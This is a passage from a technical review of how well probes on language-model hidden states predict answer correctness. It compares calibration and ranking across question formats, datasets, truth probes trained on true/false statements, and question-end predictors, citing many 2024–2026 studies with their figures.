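They compared these ordinary probes with probes trained on a deliberately weakened copy of the model, using two ways to weaken it:

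- Dropout randomly switches off parts of the copy's attention layers, which causes more errors on the easy questions.
- Unlearning trains the copy to do worse on SciQ, by raising its loss on 11,679 of the dataset's questions.

In both cases, Hager and colleagues trained the probe on the copy's hidden states and errors, then applied it to the original model, so the accuracy of the answers did not change. They chose the amount of dropout or unlearning that made the probe's scores on easy questions vary most, without using any hard questions.

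The table gives the Brier score followed by the ECE. Every test is multiple choice except MATH, which has 500 mathematics problems with open-ended answers. Hager and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, and only after it had answered.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Question end, ordinary | Question end, dropout | After answer, ordinary | After answer, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
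| GPQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.247 | 0.719 / 0.728 | 0.267 / 0.275 | 0.494 / 0.551 | 0.227 / 0.179 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 | 0.551 | 0.312 / 0.250 | 0.300 / 0.231 | 0.396 / 0.399 | 0.292 / 0.237 |
| GPQA | Gemma-3-12B | 0.323 | 0.663 / 0.667 | 0.585 / 0.585 | 0.598 / 0.610 | 0.531 / 0.533 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.366 | 0.552 / 0.565 | 0.252 / 0.125 | 0.423 / 0.455 | 0.219 / 0.100 |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 | 0.680 | 0.219 / 0.106 | 0.241 / 0.141 | 0.265 / 0.261 | 0.206 / 0.086 |
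| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-12B | 0.526 | 0.453 / 0.448 | 0.365 / 0.324 | 0.387 / 0.406 | 0.301 / 0.274 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.929 | 0.070 / 0.066 | 0.082 / 0.107 | 0.064 / 0.054 | 0.099 / 0.199 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.330 | not tested | not tested | 0.499 / 0.523 | 0.237 / 0.184 |

On MATH, the ordinary probe ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.767, but its probabilities were far too high. Only 33.0% of the answers were right, and the calibration error was 0.523, so if the probe was overconfident in every bin, its mean score was 0.853. Scores that high would have been reasonable for the easy questions it was trained on.

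Most of this error probably comes from difficulty rather than format. Llama's accuracy on MATH lies between its accuracies on the two hard multiple-choice tests, and so does the ECE of the ordinary probe after the answer. In order of accuracy, the ECEs are 0.551 on GPQA, 0.523 on MATH and 0.455 on MMLU-Pro. The AUROC on MATH is slightly higher than on GPQA (0.685) or MMLU-Pro (0.741). The open-ended format therefore had no obvious effect beyond that of lower accuracy. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one model and the tests also differ in subject.

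The training base rate also affects calibration. In a separate comparison with Llama, Hager and colleagues removed all the wrong answers from the training data, which raised the base rate from 90% to 100%. The ordinary probe's ECE rose from 0.582 to 0.747 on GPQA and from 0.481 to 0.627 on MMLU-Pro. Its AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.674 on GPQA but fell from 0.756 to 0.654 on MMLU-Pro. A probe trained on questions that the model nearly always answers correctly is therefore likely to give high scores on hard questions too, whatever their format.

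Dropout reduced the ECE on MATH from 0.523 to 0.184, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.767 to 0.687. Unlearning gave an ECE of 0.387 and an AUROC of 0.707, so both methods improved calibration but made the ranking worse. Hager and colleagues compare the effect of these methods to recalibration, with the advantage that neither needs labelled hard questions.

Even with better calibration, the scores were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones in most of these tests. A constant score equal to the model's accuracy a has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.221 on MATH, slightly better than the dropout probe's 0.237. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a probe from a weakened copy beat the constant in only two of the 12 combinations of test, model and reading position, both on MMLU-Pro after the answer. In practice, a user could not set this constant without knowing the model's accuracy in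 advance.

Dropout can also make calibration worse on easy questions. On ARC-Easy, where Llama was right 92.9% of the time, it raised the ECE after the answer from 0.054 to 0.199. Lower scores help on hard questions but hurt on easy ones, so a user needs some idea of the difficulty before choosing between the two probes. Unlearning worsened calibration less on ARC-Easy, with an ECE of 0.066.

Too much dropout also harms transfer. The average cosine similarity between the weakened and original Llama models' hidden states at the end of the question was 0.906 at a dropout rate of 0.04 and 0.493 at 0.24 (1 means that they point in the same direction). As the dropout rate rose, the probe's Brier score generally improved at first and then got worse. Hager and colleagues attribute the later decline to the growing difference between the hidden states the probe was trained on and those it was applied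 to.

### Seven datasets in three formats

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested more datasets and asked what a probe should read if it has to work on a new one. They divided seven datasets into three groups:

- short answers: TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA
- yes/no questions: BoolQ and StrategyQA
- multiple choice: CommonsenseQA and ARC

SciQ is used here without answer options, although Hager and colleagues used it with them. Each dataset supplied 1,000 to 1,221 questions, a fifth of them for testing. The prompts asked for only the final answer, with no written reasoning.

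Srey and colleagues computed 19 kinds of probe input for every answer. Some are hidden states, and others summarise the model's output probabilities, its attention, or how the hidden state changes between layers. They trained a linear probe on each kind of input and tested it on the same dataset, on another dataset in the same group, and on datasets in other groups. The table gives the AUROC for five of the 19. The first column of results averages five models, while the other two are for Qwen3-8B alone, so small differences between the first column and the other two mean little.

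| What the probe reads | Same dataset | Other dataset, same group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token and last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Hidden state averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio: attention to the prompt relative to attention to the answer so far | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
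| Internal Variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The AUROC of the hidden-state probes fell only slightly on a new dataset from the same group, but it fell to between 0.60 and 0.64 on a new group. The change of format is therefore a likely cause of the larger drop, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because the groups differ in other ways too. For example, the BoolQ prompts include a passage, and a language model graded the short answers while a program checked the others.

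The averages also include transfers to or from yes/no questions. Seven datasets give 32 ordered pairs in which the training and test sets come from different groups. Only 12 of these pairs combine multiple choice with short answers, and the other 20 involve yes/no questions. Srey and colleagues plotted results for individual datasets but printed only the averages, so the AUROC for multiple choice to short answers alone could be higher or lower than the averages in the table.

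*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also found that the direction separating right answers from wrong ones in the hidden states depends on the kind of task. The estimated directions for factual, domain-specific and calibration-oriented tasks were nearly at right angles to one another. These tasks differ in content, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of format either. As with the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues, the angles alone don't show that the directions rank answers differently.

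### Why a few numbers can transfer better than thousands

Internal Variance ranked answers almost as well across groups as within them. It consists of just three numbers. One is the average entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The other two measure how much the hidden states differ between layers. The simpler of these is the circular variance,

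V = 1 − ‖ (1/(L + 1)) Σ h_l / ‖h_l‖ ‖

where h_l is the hidden state at layer l, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and the sum runs over the initial embedding and all L layers. Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. If all the vectors point the same way, their average has length 1 and V is 0. The more the directions differ, the shorter the average and the closer V is to 1.

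Srey and colleagues suggest that probes come to rely on task-specific details in raw hidden states and attention patterns. A probe whose input is three numbers has fewer such details to learn. More complex classifiers, which can fit more of these details, generally did worse on new datasets than linear probes.

Using fewer inputs is not always better, though. A probe that used only the average of the highest token probability had an AUROC of just 0.571 on other groups. With only one input, training mainly determines whether high values are taken to mean right or wrong. For the measures of variation between layers, training on different datasets sometimes gave opposite results, so the probes ranked the same test answers in nearly reverse order. Internal Variance includes two of these measures, so it may fail for some pairs of datasets despite its good average. The ranking of the inputs also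 changed considerably when Srey and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, and no single input was best for both models.

These results concern ranking, but Srey and colleagues also plotted the ECE on new datasets, and they note that inputs with a high AUROC are not necessarily the best calibrated. However, their probes were already poorly calibrated on the datasets they were trained on, with an average ECE of 0.154 for Internal Variance, the lowest of the 19 inputs, and 0.216 for the last token's hidden state. By comparison, the TriviaQA probes of Xi and colleagues had ECEs of about 0.02.

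Several choices probably contributed to the probes' high ECE. Each probe had at most about 1,000 training answers, and Srey and colleagues stopped training at the best AUROC, regardless of calibration. A test set of about 200 answers, divided into ten bins, also produces a noticeable ECE by chance. Since the probes were not calibrated to begin with, these experiments can't show how much a change of format harms calibration.

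### Is the evidence on ranking contradictory?

Kapoor et al. and Srey et al. both found that frozen hidden-state probes do much worse on a new question format. Hager et al. seem to contradict this, because their probe was trained only on multiple-choice questions but reached an AUROC of 0.767 on MATH. Three differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

In response to Hager and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts, the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave both the letter and the text of its chosen option. This resembles a worked solution to an open-ended problem, so the hidden states after the answer may have differed less between the two formats than one would expect. In Srey and colleagues' experiments, the multiple-choice response was just a letter.

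Mathematics may also be unusually favourable. When Srey and colleagues let models reason before answering, correctness often became harder to predict from hidden states and other inputs. On MATH problems, however, reasoning could improve both accuracy and AUROC, especially for Gemma. A probe applied to the end of a worked solution may be able to detect signs of an error that a short factual answer doesn't contain.

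The multiple-choice probe's AUROC of 0.767 on MATH may still be lower than a probe trained on MATH would reach. Hager and colleagues did not train one for comparison, but Zhang and colleagues did, on a different model of the same size, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and reached 0.84. If a probe trained on MATH would do about as well on Hager and colleagues' model, the multiple-choice probe falls short by around 0.07. That gap is much smaller than the drop between Srey and colleagues' groups, but in the same direction.

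## Do probes trained on true/false statements give usable probabilities for answers to questions?

Short factual statements such as "The salmon is a fish" are convenient training data for a probe because they come with labels, so nobody has to grade a model's answers. A truth probe trained on them can score an answer to a question by treating the answer as a claim. In most experiments, such probes rank right answers above wrong ones more often than chance. There is much less evidence on whether their probabilities are accurate, because most studies measured only ranking, and the main study of calibration used test sets in which about half the answers were right.

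### Four probes trained on the same statements

In that study, Bao and colleagues trained their truth probes on simple statements about six topics, together with their negations, using the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They chose layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. They compared four kinds of probe:

- Logistic regression is the kind of probe that Xi and colleagues used.
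- A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between true and false statements. Its output is a signed distance from the boundary, which Platt scaling turns into a probability. Bao and colleagues fitted the scaling by cross-validation on the training statements.
- The mass-mean probe uses the mean hidden state of the true statements minus that of the false ones as its weight vector.
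- A small neural network with three hidden layers can also learn curved boundaries.

All four probes had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out statements about animals. With random model weights instead of trained ones, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes rely on something the model learned in training.

Bao and colleagues then applied the probes to answers without retraining them. Each test prompt contained a question or task followed by an answer, and the probe read the last token.

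| Test | Source of the answers | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | the right option and one wrong option for each of 2,850 questions | 50% |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 20 answers per question, sampled from the model | 55% |
| SciQ, science questions with a passage | the right option and one random wrong option for each of 1,000 questions | 50% |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions with a passage | "yes" or "no", with some answers flipped to balance the set | 50% |
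| XSum, news summaries | accurate and inaccurate summaries | 50% |

Probes trained on true/false statements ranked answers better than chance on both MMLU and TriviaQA. On MMLU, they had a higher AUROC than most probes trained on MMLU itself. One possible reason is that the model lacks the information to answer many exam questions. Its hidden state then doesn't encode whether an answer is right, so training on the labels for those questions adds noise. Datasets of simple statements have fewer of these noisy labels.

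### Better ranking without better calibration

Solved examples in the prompt generally raised the AUROC of all four probes. On MMLU, AUROC was almost the same whether all five examples were correct or three were wrong, so the examples probably help by showing the model the layout of the task rather than by supplying facts.

Calibration improved only for the SVM on TriviaQA. Bao and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, Mistral-7B. Ranking can improve while calibration gets worse. Suppose a probe gives 50 answers a higher score and 50 a lower one, and half of the 100 are right.

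| Prompt | Higher score | Accuracy | Lower score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.240 |
| With examples | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.245 |

With the examples in the prompt, the probe's scores separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly, but every score also rises. The probe's constant b was fitted on bare statements and isn't adjusted for the new prompt. The Brier score hardly changes because the better ranking offsets most of the resulting calibration error.

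In the tests with passages and articles, examples improved ranking but worsened calibration for several probes: logistic regression on SciQ and BoolQ, the neural network on BoolQ, and the mass-mean probe on XSum. Bao and colleagues suspect overconfidence. That would fit the case above, but high scores can also be too high while low scores are too low.

BoolQ allows a more direct test of wording. Bao and colleagues ran it with and without two extra lines listing "Yes" and "No" as the options. A yes/no question already implies both answers, so the lines add no information and the chance of guessing correctly stays at 1/2. Any change in the scores must therefore come from the wording of the prompt. The lines generally improved ranking for Llama-3.1-8B but worsened both ranking and calibration for Mistral-7B, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the weaker model having trouble with the list.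 Rewording a prompt can thus change how far a probe's scores are off even when the task stays the same, and the direction of the change can differ between models.

### Why did the support vector machine do best?

On MMLU and TriviaQA, the SVM had the best ranking and calibration of the four probes. Bao and colleagues suggest this may be because it finds the truth direction more accurately or because it has an extra Platt scaling step. Platt scaling can't explain the better ranking, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Either explanation could account for the better calibration, since the other three probes didn't use Platt scaling.

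If the training statements are easy enough for a flat boundary to separate all the true ones from the false ones, doubling the logistic regression's weights w and bias b always lowers the cross-entropy. Only the penalty on large weights then stops the scores from approaching 0 and 1. Such extreme scores suit easy statements, but they are too confident for exam questions. The mass-mean recipe has a different weakness, because no step in it fits the size of the scores to observed frequencies.

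Platt scaling on held-out statements corrects for overfitting to the training statements, but not for the move to questions, because it uses no questions. If the held-out statements are also easy, the fitted curve is steep, and the SVM too may be overconfident on harder material, even though it is the best calibrated of the four.

Other comparisons also suggest that the scaling step matters. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) tested the same four kinds of probe on true/false statements and found that logistic regression and the linear SVM were the most accurate, so the SVM has no general advantage in finding the boundary between true and false statements. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a calibration function for each kind of probe it compares, including SVM and mass-mean probes, rather than treating their raw scores as probabilities. Doing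 the same in Bao and colleagues' experiment would have shown how much of the SVM's advantage came from Platt scaling.

### What a balanced test leaves out

A strength of the MMLU test is that each question appears twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A probe that detected only the question's difficulty would score both versions the same, giving an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Bao and colleagues' probes must therefore use something about the answer, whereas the frozen probes of Kapoor and colleagues may have mostly estimated difficulty.

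However, the design fixes the base rate at 50%. The training statements have nearly the same base rate, because each negation reverses the label of the original statement, and TriviaQA's is close, at 55%. None of these tests shows what happens to the probabilities when the base rate is far from 50%, as it often is for a model's own answers.

The effect can be large. The table applies the usual base-rate correction to a probe calibrated on a balanced set. This correction assumes that right and wrong answers keep their typical hidden states, and it multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r), where r is the share of right answers.

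| Score on a balanced set | Probability if 20% of answers are right | Probability if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

A base rate of 20% correct answers is realistic. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, and the models answered about 11% to 27% of them correctly. At a 20% base rate, only about a third of the answers scored 0.7 would be correct.

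The MMLU test also evaluates probes on whether a supplied answer is true, rather than on whether the model would have answered correctly. A user could partly address this by letting the model choose an option and then scoring that option. But every wrong answer would then be one the model chose over the right one, which need not be the case for the wrong options in the balanced test. Such errors may well get higher truth scores, in which case the assumption behind the table would fail too.

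### Filtering answers at a score of 0.5

The TriviaQA test uses the model's own answers. A free answer is right exactly when the claim it makes is true, so its truth label and correctness label are the same. To show a practical application, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question, with 20 solved examples in the prompt, and kept only those that the SVM probe scored above 0.5. Of all the answers, 55.29% were right. The probe kept 80.26% of them, and 64.06% of those were right.

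The accuracy x of the rejected answers follows from these three numbers:

0.5529 = 0.8026 × 0.6406 + 0.1974 × x, so x = 0.196

About one rejected answer in five was right. For every 10,000 answers, the result is:

| | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8,026 | 5,141 | 2,885 | 64% |
| Rejected | 1,974 | 388 | 1,586 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 5,529 | 4,471 | 55% |

The filter removed only 7% of the right answers, but also only 35% of the wrong ones. It suits uses where it is important not to lose right answers. More than a third of the answers it kept were wrong, so a user who needs reliable answers would have to set a higher threshold.

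These percentages are weak evidence about calibration, because a calibrated probe and an overconfident one could both produce them. A calibrated probe's scores would average 0.64 for the kept answers and 0.20 for the rejected ones. If the kept answers had a mean score of 0.85 instead, the ECE would be at least 0.8026 × (0.85 − 0.64), or about 0.17.

These results also don't show that the probe can pick the best of the 20 answers to a question. Bao and colleagues pooled the answers to all questions, so a probe could raise the accuracy of the answers it keeps by rejecting most answers to hard questions. The MMLU test rules out that shortcut, and comparing answers to the same question would rule it out here.

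### How well does the ranking carry over?

Mahaut and colleagues tested a small change of format. They trained a neural-network probe on 54,000 statements, then tested it on PopQA questions rewritten as statements of the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]", half of them true. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many of the high-scoring statements are true. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Across seven models, the area ranged from 0.59 to 0.81, which was 0.15 to 0.31 lower than on the original statements. The drop was smallest for the larger models. The test changes the facts as well as the wording, so format accounts for only part of the drop.

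Wording alone doesn't explain such transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published truth probes with classifiers that used only the words of the statements. After training on comparisons of numbers, the word classifier was 49% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while the published probes for two Llama-2 models reached 97%.

In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) tested whether a probe trained on statements works on conversations. They built dialogues in which an assistant asserts one of 5,202 true and false statements. Using two 8-billion-parameter models, they trained a linear probe on the statements alone and applied it to the last token of each dialogue. The probe worked well when the dialogue ended with the assertion, but very poorly when small talk followed. Training on short dialogues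 didn't solve the problem.

Probes transferred much better from short dialogues to longer ones when every dialogue ended with a fixed phrase asking the model to check the conversation for truths and lies. An unrelated phrase asking for the number of letters helped too, though less. Part of the benefit therefore comes from ending every prompt in the same way.

The end of the prompt also matters in the experiments of Poulis and colleagues, where asking whether a simple fact was correct turned the truth direction by almost a right angle. Further tests narrowed down the cause:

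- Changing the final colon after "Answer" to a full stop made almost no difference.
- Removing the word "Answer" brought the direction close to that for bare statements again, even though the question "Is the following correct?" was still there.
- Replacing the question with a meaningless sentence but keeping "Answer:" also changed the direction, though less than a real question did.
- Different wordings of the request for a verdict gave very similar directions.

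The direction thus seems to change mainly when the prompt leads the model to give a verdict. In their tests on questions, Bao and colleagues applied the probe to the last token of an answer that was already written. This is more like the end of a bare statement, which may help explain why their probes transferred.

The size of the loss also depends on the kind of claim. For simple facts, AUROC dropped sharply at some layers, while for arithmetic it fell without collapsing. Layers 4 to 10 were unreliable even when the prompt didn't change. A probe trained there on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, so it ranked them almost exactly backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues used layer 12, which falls within this transition, but they included negations in the training data, which should reduce the problem.

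In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) come closest to changing only the format. They had three small models answer TriviaQA questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained a neural-network probe to predict whether the word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not predict the label from the answer or the word alone. On new TriviaQA questions in this format, the probe's AUROC was 0.76 for Gemma, 0.69 for Llama and 0.73 for Qwen.

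They then tested the same probes on TriviaQA answers without the added word. The ranking stayed well above chance for Gemma, was near chance for Llama and was not significantly better than chance for Qwen. Subject, difficulty and grading were the same, so the loss comes from the format and the token that the probe reads. Removing the word also removes the comparison the probe learned to make, which was whether the word matched the answer. A high score for a right answer then makes sense only if the model represents an unmarked answer much like one marked "True", as Gemma may do.

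### How much of the loss comes from the task?

Probes can fail on new questions even when the format stays the same. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained correctness probes on free-form answers to questions from seven datasets covering trivia, biology, reading and mathematics. The probes transferred between similar factual datasets but generally failed to transfer between dissimilar ones. A change of subject may therefore account for some of the losses in studies that train probes on true/false statements and test them on questions.

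However, the title overstates the geometry. Most pairs of weight vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60 degrees). Random vectors with 3,584 numbers, as in the main model, would typically have a similarity between about -0.02 and 0.02. The similarity of two probes also explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC was lost.

Difficulty alone can make a probe fail, even on true/false statements. Poulis and colleagues asked models to judge claims about how many cities in a list belong to a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Poulis and colleagues suggest that this kind of difficulty also explains why the probes of Bao and colleagues did less well on MMLU and TriviaQA than on simple combinations of statements.

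Retraining a probe on a new kind of text may not fully restore its performance. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements and question-answer pairs with typos, unusual word order and translation, and trained a new probe on each altered set. The AUROC still fell as the text became less like what the model had seen in training, most steeply on MMLU. Each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of text, so a failure to transfer can't explain the decline. Some of the information that separates true from false had become harder to find in the hidden states. Recalibration can't restore that information, and new probes of the kinds they tested couldn't either.

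### What remains unknown about the probabilities

Most of these results would look the same if every score were far too high. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the mean hidden state for each format and topic before using the probe. This removes any shift in the average score, so their experiment can't detect miscalibration caused by such shifts. They point out that the method can't be applied directly to a single new conversation, because the right mean is unknown. A user would need to estimate the mean or fit a separate constant for each format. Poulis and colleagues trained probes without a constant and reported only AUROC and the angles between weight vectors.

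Azizian and colleagues came closer to testing calibration by checking whether a probe's threshold carries over to a new task. They trained probes on six datasets and measured the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the probe accepts) on the seventh, aiming for at most 30%.

| Method | Mean false positive rate | 80th percentile | Share of right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
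| Default threshold | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Conformal prediction uses the scores of labelled answers to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target, provided that new answers come from the same distribution. Here the new answers came from a new task, and the standard version missed the target in some cases. The version for several tasks met the target more reliably, but it rejected about three quarters of the right answers. With the default threshold, the false positive rate averaged 0.34, but it varied so much between tasks that this mean is a poor guide to the rate on a new task. By comparison, Bao and colleagues' filter accepted about 65% of the wrong TriviaQA answers.

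Mahaut and colleagues found another kind of instability. They gave their probe about eight paraphrases of each statement. For many facts the score hardly changed, but for others its standard deviation reached 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The precision-recall area for the whole set changed much less, so a stable ranking measure can hide large changes in individual scores. The cost shows up in the Brier score. If a fact has the truth value y (0 or 1), and its paraphrases get scores with mean m and variance v, their average squared error is

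(m − y)² + v

A standard deviation of 0.3 therefore adds 0.09 to the Brier score for that fact, purely because of wording.

Calibration can also improve while ranking gets worse, even when the format stays the same. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, scored true and false statements using the probabilities that models assign to their text, without a probe. One method compares a statement's probability after an introduction that presents it as factual with its probability after one that presents it as false. On English statements, this method had an AUROC of 0.778 and an ECE of 0.158. On Thai translations of the same statements, its calibration was much better (ECE 0.064), but its ranking was worse (AUROC 0.601). A truth probe could behave the same way in a new format.

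## Does it matter whether the probe reads the question or the answer?

The truth probes of Bao and colleagues read an answer that was already in the text. A correctness probe can also read the end of the question, before the model generates anything, so software can send a hard question straight to a stronger model. But this probe estimates a different probability from one that reads the answer, and changing the question format affects the two differently.

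### Two calibrated scores for the same answer

At the end of the question, a score can only concern whatever answer the model is about to give. The probability it should match is an average over the possible answers a, weighted by how often the model gives each one:

P(correct | question) = Σ_a P(a | question) · P(correct | question, a)

Suppose a model is asked which UK city first became a European City of Culture, and it answers "Glasgow", which is right, 40% of the time and "York", which is wrong, 60% of the time. A question-end probe that gives the average correctness, 0.4, is calibrated because 40% of the answers with that score are right. An answer-position probe that gives 1 to Glasgow and 0 to York is also calibrated.

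Both probes have an ECE of zero, but the Brier score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24 for the question-end probe and 0 for the answer-end probe. In general, when the question's score is the average of its answers' scores, the gap in Brier score, which ECE does not measure, equals the mean squared difference between the two kinds of score.

The question-end probability also depends on how the model, or the software around it, chooses the final answer. In the example, the model's knowledge stays the same while the right score ranges from 0 to 0.92:

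| How the final answer is chosen | Counts as correct if | Right question-end score |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | the sample is right | 0.40 |
| Always the most likely answer | that answer is right | 0.00 |
| Majority vote over five samples | the winning answer is right | 0.32 |
| Five samples | at least one is right | 0.92 |

A question-end probe trained on single samples would therefore be overconfident on this question if the software later took a majority vote. The scores for the answers Glasgow and York would still be 1 and 0.

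### What the prompt has already shown

A change of format has a similar effect. Suppose listing the options helps the model recognise Glasgow, so it now picks Glasgow 70% of the time. The correct question-end score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, while the correct scores for the two answers don't change. In principle, then, a probe that judges the answer should lose less calibration when the format changes than one that predicts success from the question.

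The information available to a probe at the end of the prompt also depends on the question format. By the end of a multiple-choice prompt, the model has processed every candidate answer, and its hidden state may largely determine which letter comes next. An open-ended prompt contains no candidates. A true/false prompt contains one proposed answer, so a truth probe at the end of it can score that answer. Probes in two papers may therefore measure different things even if both read the last prompt token.

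### Predicting success from the question

Kadavath and colleagues built the averaging into the training data for their P(IK) predictor. For each question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The cross-entropy on these copies is lowest when the predictor's score is 2/3, the share of right answers.

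This share doesn't always measure knowledge, even when the question has no printed options. A footnote in the paper gives an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick at random and still be right about three quarters of the time.

P(IK) was very well calibrated on held-out TriviaQA questions for the larger models, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. The table gives results for a 52-billion-parameter model trained either on TriviaQA alone or on the first four tasks listed. In LAMBADA, the task is to predict the last word of a passage. Every task requires a generated answer, so these results show the effect of changing the task, not of switching to or from multiple choice.

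| Test | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, TriviaQA only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Better ranking did not mean better calibration on arithmetic. The predictor trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems better than it ranked trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse. On LAMBADA, it gave uniformly low scores. Most of the errors were underconfidence, but the predictor trained on four tasks was overconfident on GSM8K. The direction of the error therefore depended on both the training data and the test.

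Much of what P(IK) learned may be general question difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models on the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's mean P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's mean was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Each model's mean was higher on the questions it got right, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points.

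Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a much simpler question-end probe that leaves the language model unchanged. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and deliberately avoided multiple choice, so that lucky guesses would not affect the labels. Like the mass-mean probe of Bao and colleagues, it uses a difference of means as its weight vector w, here between the hidden states before right and wrong answers. The score is

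score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two means. This score can be any number. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not turn it into a probability, so their results contain no information about calibration.

They trained the probe on TriviaQA and compared it with a classifier that used only a separate model's text embedding of the question. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

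| Test | Question-end probe | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

The text classifier did better than the probe on TriviaQA itself for five of the six models, but it lost most of its advantage on new subjects, where the probe usually did better. The hidden state must therefore contain information about the model's own ability that isn't in the wording of the question.

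The probe failed on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. This is mainly a failure of transfer, because probes trained and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well on all six datasets. Answer options can't explain the failure either, since none of these datasets has any.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained question-end probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. The AUROC was above 0.7 in many settings. They trained separate probes for different ways of choosing the answer, and the results confirm that these are different targets. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.84 when the model always gave its most likely answer and 0.76 for a majority vote over five samples. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the majority vote had the higher AUROC, at 0.85 compared with 0.68 for the most likely answer.

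When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its majority-vote accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe reading the end of the question fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be partly because more of the outcome is determined after the question ends when the model reasons for longer. That can't explain the whole drop, because a small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was present at the end of the question in a form that the linear probe couldn't use.

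The AUROCs are averages over three datasets, one of which is a single year of the AIME competition, so chance may account for part of the drop. But in a separate test on about 4,000 competition problems, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates also fell, from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. The same hidden states predicted how hard the problems were for human students with a correlation of about 0.83 at every effort level. As with P(IK), general difficulty seems easier to predict from the question than this particular model's chance of success.

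Question-end probes can perform worse on a new dataset even when the kind of task stays the same. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, trained probes on Gemma-3-4B with nine medical datasets and five reading-comprehension datasets, all with open-ended questions. Average AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558 when probes were tested on a different medical dataset, and from 0.759 to 0.709 when they were tested on a different reading-comprehension dataset. Probes transferred between the two tasks did no better than chance.

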